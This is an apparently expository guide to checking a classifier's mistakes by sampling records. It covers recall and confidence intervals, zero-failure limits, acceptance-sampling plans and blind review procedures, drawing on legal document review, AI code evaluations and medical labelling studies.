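The researcher confirmed 48 of 58 flagged edits, which suggests that about 1,359 of all 1,642 flagged edits were real. With about 133 misses, the program's recall comes to 91%. Ignoring the strata and applying the sample's rate of 4 misses in 35 edits to all 6,592 unflagged edits would give a recall of only 64%.

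The 91% recall estimate is fragile, however, because 13 edits represent 5,861. If one of the 13 had been a miss, the estimated number of misses would have risen by about 450 and recall would have dropped to 70%. Dhananjeyan and U sensibly give an uncertainty range for each stratum instead of one for recall. The researcher also could not decide on 27 of the 120 edits, most of which the program had not flagged, and left them out of the calculation. The program may do worse on edits that a person finds hard to judge.

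### Why agreement cases belong in the pile

An elusion test samples only the documents that nobody has read, so a recall estimate based on it assumes that reviewers judged the other documents correctly. Douglas Forrest illustrates this with an invented example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article for specialists in electronic evidence. Of five million documents, reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and have left four million unread. An elusion test finds that 2% of the unread documents are relevant, which gives 80,000 misses and a recall of 76%. If an expert also samples the documents that the reviewers read, and finds that 10% of the "relevant" ones are irrelevant and 40% of the "irrelevant" ones are relevant, then the reviewers correctly marked 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, and recall is 37%.

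Forrest advises plaintiffs, who gain from stricter tests, and he chose a high error rate for the reviewers. Real gaps between reported and actual recall can still be large. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to search 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes one of them, which used a ranking program and a team of 24 people. According to ACEDS, the elusion test for that search found no relevant documents in the discard pile, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified it, put recall at 64%. The team had opened the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant.

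US courts have ordered a design that covers this gap. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a federal court in Illinois required random samples of 500 documents that the review had found relevant, 500 that a person had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the program had excluded unread. The parties had to mix all 3,000 together without showing which group each came from. A lawyer who knew the case then judged them, and the parties scaled the results up by the size of each group. A Virginia court used a similar plan with two groups in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020).

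Litigants still argue about how to validate document searches. In April 2025, Express Scripts proposed a narrower sample in a case about insulin prices, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025). The judge was concerned that this could make the recall figure unreliable and ordered the company to sample from all the documents instead. In July 2026, the parties in the Zelis litigation were disputing how to validate a search, according to their *Joint Status Report* (2026).

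For a classifier with a labelled test set, the equivalent is the four-group sample, with all the cases shuffled together. It includes cases where the classifier and the label agree, so the officer can check labels that an error review never reaches. If the officer reads 20 of the 1,640 true negatives, each one represents 82 records. Finding one that is actually positive would therefore change the recall estimate more than overturning several labels among the 45 apparent false negatives.

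Agreement cases also keep the officer from knowing that every record is in dispute. In an ordinary error review, an officer who learns that the model marked a record positive can work out that the label is negative, so hiding the label is useless. Even an officer who sees neither answer knows that either the model or a colleague got the record wrong, and may look harder than usual for reasons to overturn the label. Forrest mentions a similar risk in elusion tests, where reviewers know that every document came from the discard pile. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) treat independent judgements as a condition for any valid estimate of recall.

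### Control cases

A control case is a case whose answer has already been settled by other means. The agency mixes control cases into the pile to test the reviewer. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a high rejection rate comes from poor work or a strict reviewer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used controls in a study of AI-written code for SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI audited. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, and said whether they would accept each one into their project. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers knew that some changes were human-written, but not which ones.

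The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. All of these changes had already passed a real review, so much of the disagreement probably came from taste or changing standards. The reviewers rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. Before this adjustment, the models scored on average 35 percentage points lower with the reviewers than on the automatic tests. Afterwards, the gap was 24 points. Without controls, METR would have attributed the other 11 points to the models as well. The adjustment assumes that the reviewers were as strict with AI-written code as with human code, but they may sometimes have guessed which was which.

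METR was less careful with the changes that had failed the automatic tests. It left them out of the main review and counted them all as rejected. To support this, it reported that reviewers had looked at 31 such changes, covering 27 programming tasks, and found valid work in only one task. But the 31 came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, so the rate of 1 in 27 may not hold for the rest.

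The agency could make its own controls from records that two specialists have already discussed and settled. If the officer, judging blind, contradicted the settled answer in 6 of 30 controls, the director would have reason to doubt some of the 14 labels that the officer overturned.

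## How many cases to read

The officer overturned 8 of the 20 sampled false positives, or 40%. Another random sample of 20 from the same 60 could easily have given 5 or 11. Results from larger samples vary less but take more of the officer's time. The agency therefore must work out how far it can rely on 20 records and how many it would need to apply its acceptance rule.

### The range around a small sample

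A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample to estimate a true value, here the share of labels that are wrong. If the agency drew many samples of 20 and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share. People often read a single interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this confuses it with a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics and needs an assumption about which values were plausible before seeing the data. Both kinds of interval account only for chance in which cases were drawn, not for the officer's own mistakes, which a larger sample would not remove.

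Most textbooks give this formula, where *p* is the share found in the sample and *n* is the number of cases:

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval assumes that the averages of large samples follow a bell curve, and 20 cases are too few for this to hold well. If the officer finds 1 failure in 20, the interval runs from −5% to 15%. If the officer finds none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 20 clean cases prove the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues got both kinds of result when they applied the formula to language models' scores on a published test of 20 questions.

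The textbook interval also misses the true value more often than it should. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. More cases don't always help. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that if the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because, with 592 cases, an interval based on exactly one failure ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of samples that size contain exactly one failure.

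A better method, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, goes through every possible true share and keeps those that would not make the sample's result surprising. The limits of the range are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 of 20, this is (0.496 ± 0.235)/1.192, or 22% to 61%.

The exact method, also called Clopper–Pearson, calculates the chances directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Its lower limit is the share at which 8 or more of 20 labels would be wrong only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the share at which 8 or fewer would be wrong only 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

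| Officer's finding | Textbook formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 19% to 61% | 22% to 61% | 19% to 64% |
| 6 of 20 | 10% to 50% | 15% to 52% | 12% to 54% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 17% |

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a similar Bayesian one, and Bowyer and colleagues give much the same advice. The exact method makes more sense when an acceptance rule requires a guarantee.

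The agency's results are therefore very imprecise. Labelling mistakes could account for about 20% to 60% of the apparent false positives and 15% to 52% of the apparent false negatives. The records manager can say that many of the disputed labels are wrong, but not that most are, or that one kind of label is wrong more often than the other.

These methods assume that the sample is a small part of a large group. The officer read a third of the 60 apparent false positives, so for those 60 records alone the interval should be nearly a fifth narrower. The full width applies if the agency wants to draw conclusions about similar records outside the test. The officer could also read the other 65 disputed records, which would take about 11 hours at ten minutes each and would remove the sampling uncertainty about the disputed labels in the test.

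If there are too many records to read them all, reviewers can read a sample, but halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. Finding 32 wrong labels in a sample of 80 would give a range of 30% to 51% for the share of labels that are wrong.

The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 20 records came from four families, five from each, and the model tended to get all of a family's records right or all of them wrong. The officer would then learn little more from the 20 records than from four. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual intervals were too narrow for questions grouped in this way, and that only a Bayesian method that took the groups into account worked well at every sample size they tried. The agency can mostly avoid the problem by drawing one record per family.

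### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose the officer reads 20 random cases and finds no serious mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, each case has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of failure, and all *n* cases have a (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* chance. The highest rate that still gives a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 cases this is 14%. The agency can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that.

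The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 3/*n* is a quick approximation of the limit. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, taking it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

| Cases read, none a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
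| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

Eypasch applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None had reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, and one surgical team had called its technique "the method of choice". Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Under the rule, those limits correspond to series of about 750 and 25 operations.

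The nuclear-weapons classifier raised no false alarms on roughly 80 harmless prompts, so by the same formula its false-positive rate could have been as high as 3.7%.

A larger collection does not need a larger sample, because the formula contains only the number of cases read. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on database searches that use language models, makes the same point about clean samples in its own checks. Showing that at least 90% of a group is correct takes 29 clean cases, whether the group contains a thousand records or a million.

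Statistical software may give a slightly higher limit than the table. According to GraphPad's manual page *the meaning of 95 confidence when the numerator is zero*, the program still leaves a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the upper limit, even though the rate can't be below zero. The "95%" interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence, which is why the exact method gives 17% rather than 14% for 0 of 20 in the earlier table.

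An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the likely rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the limit in later decisions can backfire. Suppose the agency finds no errors in 20 cases from one model and none in 200 from another. The upper limits are 14% for the first model and 1.5% for the second. They differ only because the agency tested the first model on fewer cases, so they don't show that it is nine times as dangerous.

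Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the sample with existing knowledge, such as how often similar models fail. Without such knowledge, a Bayesian calculation isn't much help when the sample has no failures, because the result depends on an arbitrary starting assumption. For example, after 20 cases with no failures, two standard neutral assumptions give average failure rates of 4.5% and 2.4%. But a project team could choose an optimistic starting assumption, so the upper limit is the safer basis for an acceptance rule.

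### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long faced a similar problem. A buyer can't test every part in a delivery, so the buyer tests a random sample and sends the delivery back if too many of the sampled parts are defective. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's engineering handbook explains the method in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, where a simple plan consists of two numbers, the sample size *n* and the largest number of failures *c* that still passes. The zero-failure plan in the agency's acceptance rule is the case where *c* is 0.

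Any plan can reject a delivery that is good enough or accept one that is unacceptably bad. The chance of the first error is called the producer's risk, and the chance of the second is called the consumer's risk. For a classifier, the developers bear the producer's risk, as does the agency if it loses a useful tool. The consumer's risk falls mostly on the people in the records.

To see both risks, one calculates the chance of passing for each possible failure rate. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, the chance of finding exactly *d* failures in *n* cases from a large group is

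*n*! / (*d*!(*n* − *d*)!) × *pᵈ*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ⁻ᵈ*

The chance of passing is the sum of the results for *d* = 0 to *c*. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots this chance against *p*. The table gives points on the curves of four plans, the last of which is NIST's example.

| True failure rate | 20 cases, no failures allowed | 20 cases, 1 allowed | 35 cases, 1 allowed | 52 cases, 3 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
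| 1% | 82% | 98% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 67% | 94% | 85% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | 74% | 47% | 74% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% | 12% | 22% |
| 20% | 1% | 7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Suppose the agency tests the model on 20 records that really need follow-up and rejects it if it makes even one critical miss. Suppose also that a third of the model's misses are critical, so that it makes critical misses on 5% of such records, or about 150 of the 3,000 in a year. The model would still pass the test 36% of the time. A model with twice that rate of critical misses would pass 12% of the time.

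A team that finds the zero-failure plan too harsh might propose allowing one failure. With 20 cases, this would raise the chance of passing the model with 5% critical misses to 74%, so an agency that allows one failure should also read more cases. With 35 cases and one failure allowed, a model with a 10% failure rate still passes only 12% of the time, but one with a 1% rate passes 95% of the time, up from 82% with 20 cases and no failures allowed.

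Reading more cases while still allowing no failures protects families better but rejects more good models. With 299 cases, a model that fails on only one case in 200 would pass 22% of the time.

The agency can also start from the risks it will accept. Suppose it wants to pass a model with a 2% failure rate at least 95% of the time, and to pass a model with a 10% failure rate at most 10% of the time. No formula gives *n* and *c* directly, but a computer can find them by trying combinations. The smallest plan that works is to review 65 cases and pass the model if three or fewer are failures.

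A two-stage plan often reduces the number of cases the officer has to read. The officer could read 20 cases, pass the model if there are no failures, and reject it if there are two or more. After exactly one failure, the officer reads 20 more cases and passes the model only if those have no failures. A model with a 1% failure rate passes 95% of the time, and the officer reads about 23 cases on average. A model with a 10% failure rate passes 15% of the time.

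### Testing until the model passes

The second stage is legitimate because the agency planned it and included it in the calculation. It would be different if a team failed the 20-case test and then tried again with another 20. With up to three attempts, a model with a 10% failure rate has a 32% chance of passing at least once, and one with a 5% rate has a 74% chance.

The same bias arises when developers keep improving a model and test each version on the same cases until one passes. Scores vary by chance, so the version that passes has probably been lucky. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, give an example from legal document review. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant, and a team wants to find half of them. It draws a random sample beforehand and stops once it has found half of the sampled documents. With a sample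 of ten, the team will on average stop after finding only 45% of the collection.

Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, propose that developers first finish the classifier, using any methods they like. They then choose the size of the test, draw new cases and run the test once. If their earlier estimates of its performance were too optimistic, the classifier is more likely to fail, but the test result is still valid.

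Bagdouri and colleagues leave the test size until last because a model that barely meets the limit needs a much larger test than one that easily beats it. Suppose the agency wants 95% confidence that its model meets the 10% limit on misses, and the developers want a four-in-five chance of passing. If the model's true miss rate is 5%, the test needs about 180 real positives. If the rate is 8%, it needs about 1,300.

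The version with the lower cut-off missed 8% of positives when judged against the labels. The agency's whole test set contains 300 positives, and even if every label were right, missing 24 of them would give an interval of 5% to 12% for the miss rate. Collecting 1,300 positives by random sampling would require judging about 8,700 records, since 15% of records are positive. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in checking a program that scans AI systems' work for rule violations. The precision of the recall estimate depends on the number of real violations in the sample, and random sampling finds few of them if they are rare.

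The limit on false positives is even harder to test. The lower cut-off gives 29% false positives against a limit of 30%. Showing that difference reliably would take about 13,000 marked records, and the model marks only 3,900 a year. The original version gives 19% false positives, so about 100 marked records would be enough to show that it is under the limit.

The agency could instead compare the sample percentage with the limit and ignore the interval. The officer could then read fewer cases, but a model exactly at the limit would pass about half the time, however many cases the officer reads. When it writes the rule, the agency should decide which comparison to use. If it wants 95% confidence, developers have to aim well inside the limits.

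### Rare misses in a large pile

Fifty clean cases are weak evidence if the model rejects a very large number of records. Suppose another agency searches an archive for a rare kind of case. Its model flags 1,250 records, of which 1,000 are real positives, and rejects 100,000. Staff have read every flagged record, so the calculation treats the 1,000 as known.

The officer reads 50 random rejected records, as in an elusion test, and finds no misses. By the zero-failure formula, up to 5.8% of the rejected records, or about 5,800, could still be positive. With 1,000 positives found, recall could be as low as 1,000/6,800, or about 15%.

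The number of records the officer should read depends on the recall the agency wants to show. *SemReuse* gives the number of misses allowed as *G*(1 − *t*)/*t*, where *G* is the number of positives found and *t* is the target recall. For 90% recall, this is 1,000 × 0.1/0.9, or 111 misses, which is 0.11% of the rejected records. To show that the miss rate is no higher than this, the officer would need to read about 2,700 rejected records and find no misses.

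| Rejected records read, none a miss | Misses could still number | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,800 | 15% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 25% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 77% |
| 2,700 | 111 | 90% |
| 5,700 | 53 | 95% |

At one minute per record, reading 2,700 records takes 45 hours. Bagdouri and colleagues mention that lawyers who do such work may charge $400 to $800 an hour, so the reading would cost $18,000 to $36,000.

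A simple random sample of the rejected records is about as efficient as any other method of ruling out misses, up to a constant factor. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that when there are no misses, ruling out *m* misses among *N* rejected records requires reading a number of them roughly proportional to *N*/*m*. This holds even if reviewers also read every flagged record and choose each rejected record based on the ones they have already read.

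Recall can be low even when misses are a small share of the collection. If 1% of a collection is relevant, as in an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, and misses make up 0.5% of the collection, the classifier has missed half of the relevant items.

Lawyers have made a similar mistake. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal document review on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points on the elusion rate, not on recall. Suppose the officer reads 2,399 of the 100,000 rejected records and finds three misses. This suggests about 125 misses in total and a recall of 89%, but by Wilson's method there could be anywhere from about 40 to 370 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 73% to 96%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes choosing a sample by its margin of error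 because this makes recall estimates seem more precise than they are. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) notes that errors are particularly serious when the group is large and relevant documents are rare.

Even 2,700 is on the low side. If staff had not read all the flagged records, the 1,000 real positives among them would also be an estimate. Suppose the officer reads 200 of the 1,250 flagged records and finds 160 real positives. The lower end of the Wilson interval is then about 920 real positives among the 1,250, and the agency has to split its 5% chance of error between the flagged and rejected samples. To show 90% recall, it would need to read about 3,600 rejected records and find no positives.

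The other reason to read more records is to reduce the risk of rejecting a good model. If the model had missed 50 positives, its recall would be 95%, but a random sample of 2,700 rejected records would have only about a one-in-four chance of containing none of them. If the agency instead read about 9,500 records and allowed up to five misses, this model would pass about two-thirds of the time.

### One in twenty-five

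A sample can be large enough as a whole and still contain too few of the cases that matter. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested AI systems that list events, such as an arrest or the use of a Taser, in video from British police officers' body cameras. To measure how often the systems reported events that the footage did not support, they used another language model as a judge and checked its decisions against human ones.

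To check the judge, two people independently compared 100 reported events, 25 from each of four systems, with the footage. They did not see the judge's answers, and they settled disagreements by discussion or with the help of a third person. They found 75 events supported and 25 unsupported, counting partly supported and uncertain events as unsupported. The judge agreed with them on 96 events. Wilson's method gives a fairly precise range of 90% to 98% for that agreement.

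In police work, the judge's worst mistake is to accept an unsupported event, because a false statement could then enter a record. It accepted 1 of the 25 unsupported events, or 4%. The interval runs from 0.7% to 19.5%, so, as Mustafa and Husain acknowledge, the judge could plausibly accept up to one in five. The 75 supported events don't narrow that range. Even if the judge had rejected all 25 unsupported events, its false acceptance rate could still have been as high as 11%.

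If the true rate is about 4%, bringing the top of the interval down to 10% would take roughly 100 unsupported events. At the proportion of unsupported events in this sample, that means checking 400 events. Mustafa and Husain could have checked fewer by drawing more of the sample from events the judge had rejected, since most of those are unsupported. But they would still have needed many events the judge had accepted, because all its false acceptances are among those.

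### Sample sizes for different purposes

The table assumes random, independent cases, 95% confidence and, where it gives a model's true rate, a four-in-five chance of passing.

| Purpose | Cases to read |
|---|---|
| Find the common causes of the model's mistakes | 20 to 30 of each type of error. A cause behind one error in ten will appear at least once in 20 cases 88% of the time. |
| Estimate the share of disputed labels that are wrong, to within about 10 percentage points | About 100 of each type, or all of them if there are fewer |
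| Show that a failure rate is no higher than 10%, 5% or 1% | 29, 59 or 299, with no failures |
| Pass a model with 2% failures at least 95% of the time, and one with 10% at most 10% of the time | 65, with up to 3 failures |
| Show that the model misses no more than 10% of real positives | About 180 real positives if it truly misses 5%, and 1,300 if it misses 8% |
| Show that no more than 30% of marked records are false positives | About 100 marked records if the true share is 19%, and 13,000 if it is 29% |
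| Show recall of at least 90% when the model has found 1,000 positives and rejected 100,000 records | About 2,700 rejected records, with no misses |
| Show that an automated judge accepts no more than about 10% of unsupported claims, if it accepted 4% in the sample | About 100 unsupported claims |

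## Running the review and recording each judgement

Even a large sample gives a wrong figure if seeing the model's output makes the officer more likely to agree with it. The agency's officer knew that all 40 records were in dispute and how the model had classified each one. The officer may therefore have overturned some of the 14 labels more because of the model's output than because of the records.

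### How much a suggested answer sways people

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 paid online workers. In the main experiment, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, choosing from a list of 20 labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Workers who had no help confirmed 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had assigned. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, they confirmed 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them.

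The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 output against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. An agency whose officer only confirms or corrects the model's output risks reporting a higher score than it would if the officer labelled without seeing that output.

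GPT-4's suggestions saved the workers no time, but made them more confident and more likely to agree with one another. All five workers chose GPT-4's label in 8% of cases without suggestions, and in 38% when the screen highlighted that label. Agreement between two officers is therefore weak evidence that they are right if both have seen the model's output.

Those workers were not experts, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist better. Other research suggests that they do, but that wrong suggestions still greatly reduce their accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were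 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The evidence closest to an official's review is much older. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, tested how well a US health statistics agency checked the codes its staff assigned to medical conditions on death certificates. Two experts recoded each certificate in a sample, one working blind and the other able to see the codes of the original coder and one checker. The original coders' estimated error rate was 4.27% based on the blind experts' codes, but 3.05% based on those of the experts who saw the earlier codes. Seeing the earlier codes apparently led experts to miss or excuse more than a quarter of the errors.

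People also miss some types of error more than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, but only 31% of those that broke a written rule about which emissions to count. People who liked AI missed more errors than people who distrusted it, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. A reviewing officer mostly applies a written definition, the kind of checking the workers did worst.

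### The session, step by step

To reduce this influence, the agency could take 20 random records from each of the four groups, add some control cases, and have the officer judge all of them blind. At ten minutes each, the 80 sampled records would take a little over 13 hours, so the officer would need several sittings.

The officer works from a written definition that someone else has already tried out. If the definition is loose, the officer may apply it strictly in the first sitting and leniently in the last. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting language models, cites an analysis of the guidelines that language researchers write for human evaluators, which found that 77% had at least one of eight common flaws, such as an ambiguous definition or a neglected edge case. The agency can check its own definition for these flaws before using an expert's time.

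The officer next judges about ten practice records from outside the sample that have settled answers, seeing the answer after each one and discussing any difference. In the blood cell labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people likewise got feedback on every practice image but none during the main task. Feedback during the real review could teach the officer to predict the answers.

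A clerk who takes no part in the judging then removes the model's output, its score, the label and any notes that staff added after the day of sorting, shuffles the records and renumbers them. Without shuffling, the officer might notice that similar cases are grouped together, and tiredness would affect the last group most. The choice of the first few cases may matter less. When Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, people checked the next seven about equally well.

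The officer now judges each record, and the computer locks the entry to prevent anchoring, which the UK's Forensic Science Regulator describes as relying too heavily on an initial piece of information. Some forensic laboratories use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. *Biased and Biasing* explains that examiners study the evidence before they see anything about a suspect. The FBI moved towards this procedure partly because its examiners had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake, because the examiners had let Mayfield's print influence how they read the unclear one. Similarly, an officer who knows that the model marked a record positive can look for a sentence to justify that label.

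The officer should not know how close the model is to its limits either. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites research in which fingerprint examiners, after hearing about an erroneous match, often changed their earlier decisions from "match" to "non-match" or "cannot decide".

After the officer has judged every record, the clerk reveals the model's output and the label for each one, and the officer enters a second judgement. Revealing them one record at a time would save some rereading, but the officer would learn the model's patterns and begin to anticipate its output.

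The second judgement is meant to catch oversights. In the death-certificate study, experts who saw earlier codes made fewer slips of their own than experts who didn't see them (0.56% against 1.26%). *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of people and language models labelling texts in several languages, also hid the model's output until people had made a first judgement. The output included examples that they had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. A senior officer may gain less from the second look. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists.

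However, a reviewer who changes a judgement after seeing the classifier's output is not always correcting a mistake. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students examine 50 knee X-rays for arthritis and record a diagnosis before and after seeing a classifier's output. Measured against the public labels for the X-rays, the students changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. But when a radiologist and two trainees graded the images blind and then settled their differences, they placed 23 of the 50 in a grade too uncertain to call either way. Most of the improvement had come from those 23. On the other 27, measured against the panel's grades, the students changed 61 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The classifier had learned from labels in the same public collection, so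 on uncertain images it mainly moved the students towards that collection's conventions.

The clerk can reduce this effect by first showing the two answers without saying which is the model's. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that the stated source of a judgement, human or AI, swayed people assessing faulty arguments, even those who used AI often.

The agency should decide before the review whether to count the officer's blind judgement or the later one, made after seeing the model's answer. The blind judgement is safer for error rates. The agency could accept a change if the officer points to a passage that he or she had overlooked, but officers will search harder for such a passage when they have disagreed with the model. The agency should report the error rate both ways and tell the director if the model passes only on the later judgements.

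### When blind review is impossible or wasteful

Blind review takes longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two people checked the emotions a language model had found in 40 Polish texts. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without seeing the model's output, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the team dropped blind review for the next 160 texts. The test was weak because it involved only two people, who judged by intuition, without definitions. At that rate, seeing the output would save the agency's officer about four and a half of the 13 hours, which is not much for a model that will sort 20,000 records a year.

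The officer can't always review a record blind, because a later note in it may reveal the answer, or the officer may remember the family or have written the original label. The agency can pass these records to someone else, or mark them on the form and check whether the results change without them. Hiding the answers also achieves little if the officer reviews only disputed records.

Blind review is unsuitable for finding out why the model failed, because the officer needs to see the model's output, and preferably its score and any explanation. The same applies to checking whether developers have fixed a known fault. An agency can do both kinds of review by having the officer judge each case blind and then look for causes after disclosure. If the only purpose is to find causes, the blind stage is a waste of time.

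### The record form

The officer fills in one form for each record. The table shows the form's fields, filled in for an invented case. At the start of the record, a housing specialist is working with the family. According to a later note, the specialist closed the case in October, and the last line reads "Landlord wants them out by the 30th." The record is labelled positive, but the model marked it negative.

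| Field | What to enter | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Position in the shuffled pile | 52 |
| Sampling group and weight | The clerk enters these and hides them until disclosure. | Apparent false negative; 45/20 = 2.25 |
| Definition version | The version in force when the officer judged the case | 2 |
| First judgement | Positive, negative, borderline or cannot tell from the record | Positive |
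| Certainty | Sure, fairly sure or unsure | Fairly sure |
| Passage relied on | The words that decided the matter. For a negative, the words that came closest to a positive. | "Landlord wants them out by the 30th"; note that the specialist closed the case |
| Severity | For every positive: critical, serious or minor if nobody noticed the need | Critical: the family could lose their home |
| Time taken | The computer records it. | 12 minutes |
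| *After disclosure* | | |
| Second judgement | The category again, with a reason for any change | Positive, unchanged |
| Was the model wrong? | Yes, no or unclear | Yes |
| Was the mistake understandable? | Yes or no, with a reason | Yes: the opening lines say that a specialist is involved |
| Cause of error | One item from a short list, plus a note | Out-of-date statement treated as current |

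The officer grades severity before learning of the model's mistake, so that this knowledge can't soften the grade. The form asks for a passage whichever way the officer decides, because people avoid answers that create extra work. When Beck and colleagues required workers to type in the correct value for every figure they rejected, the workers rejected fewer figures. The time taken can help identify records that the officer skimmed, but it is a poor measure of quality. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time and accuracy.

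"Cannot tell from the record" means that a fact is missing, as when a note reads only "housing problem, see email". "Borderline" means that the facts are there but the definition does not settle the case, as when a landlord has threatened to end a lease but has not given notice. Both count as unclear under the agency's acceptance rule, but rewriting the definition helps only with borderline records. The others need fuller notes from caseworkers. For borderline records, the form could also have a field for which way the officer leans. Harris and French let their experts enter every code they found acceptable, as long as they named a first choice.

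Counting borderline cases differently can reverse a finding. Baltay and colleagues measured how often students accepted a wrong output from the classifier. When the researchers counted uncertain X-rays as healthy, 247 of the 354 mistakes were false alarms. When they counted them as arthritis, all 533 mistakes were missed cases of the disease.

The form also needs separate fields for whether the model was wrong and whether its mistake was understandable. The invented case is both an understandable mistake and a critical miss, so it would be enough to fail the model under the agency's rule. If the form had a single box for "acceptable error", the officer might well have ticked it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists made a similar separation when they assessed criticisms of research papers, judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant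 and whether it had enough evidence.

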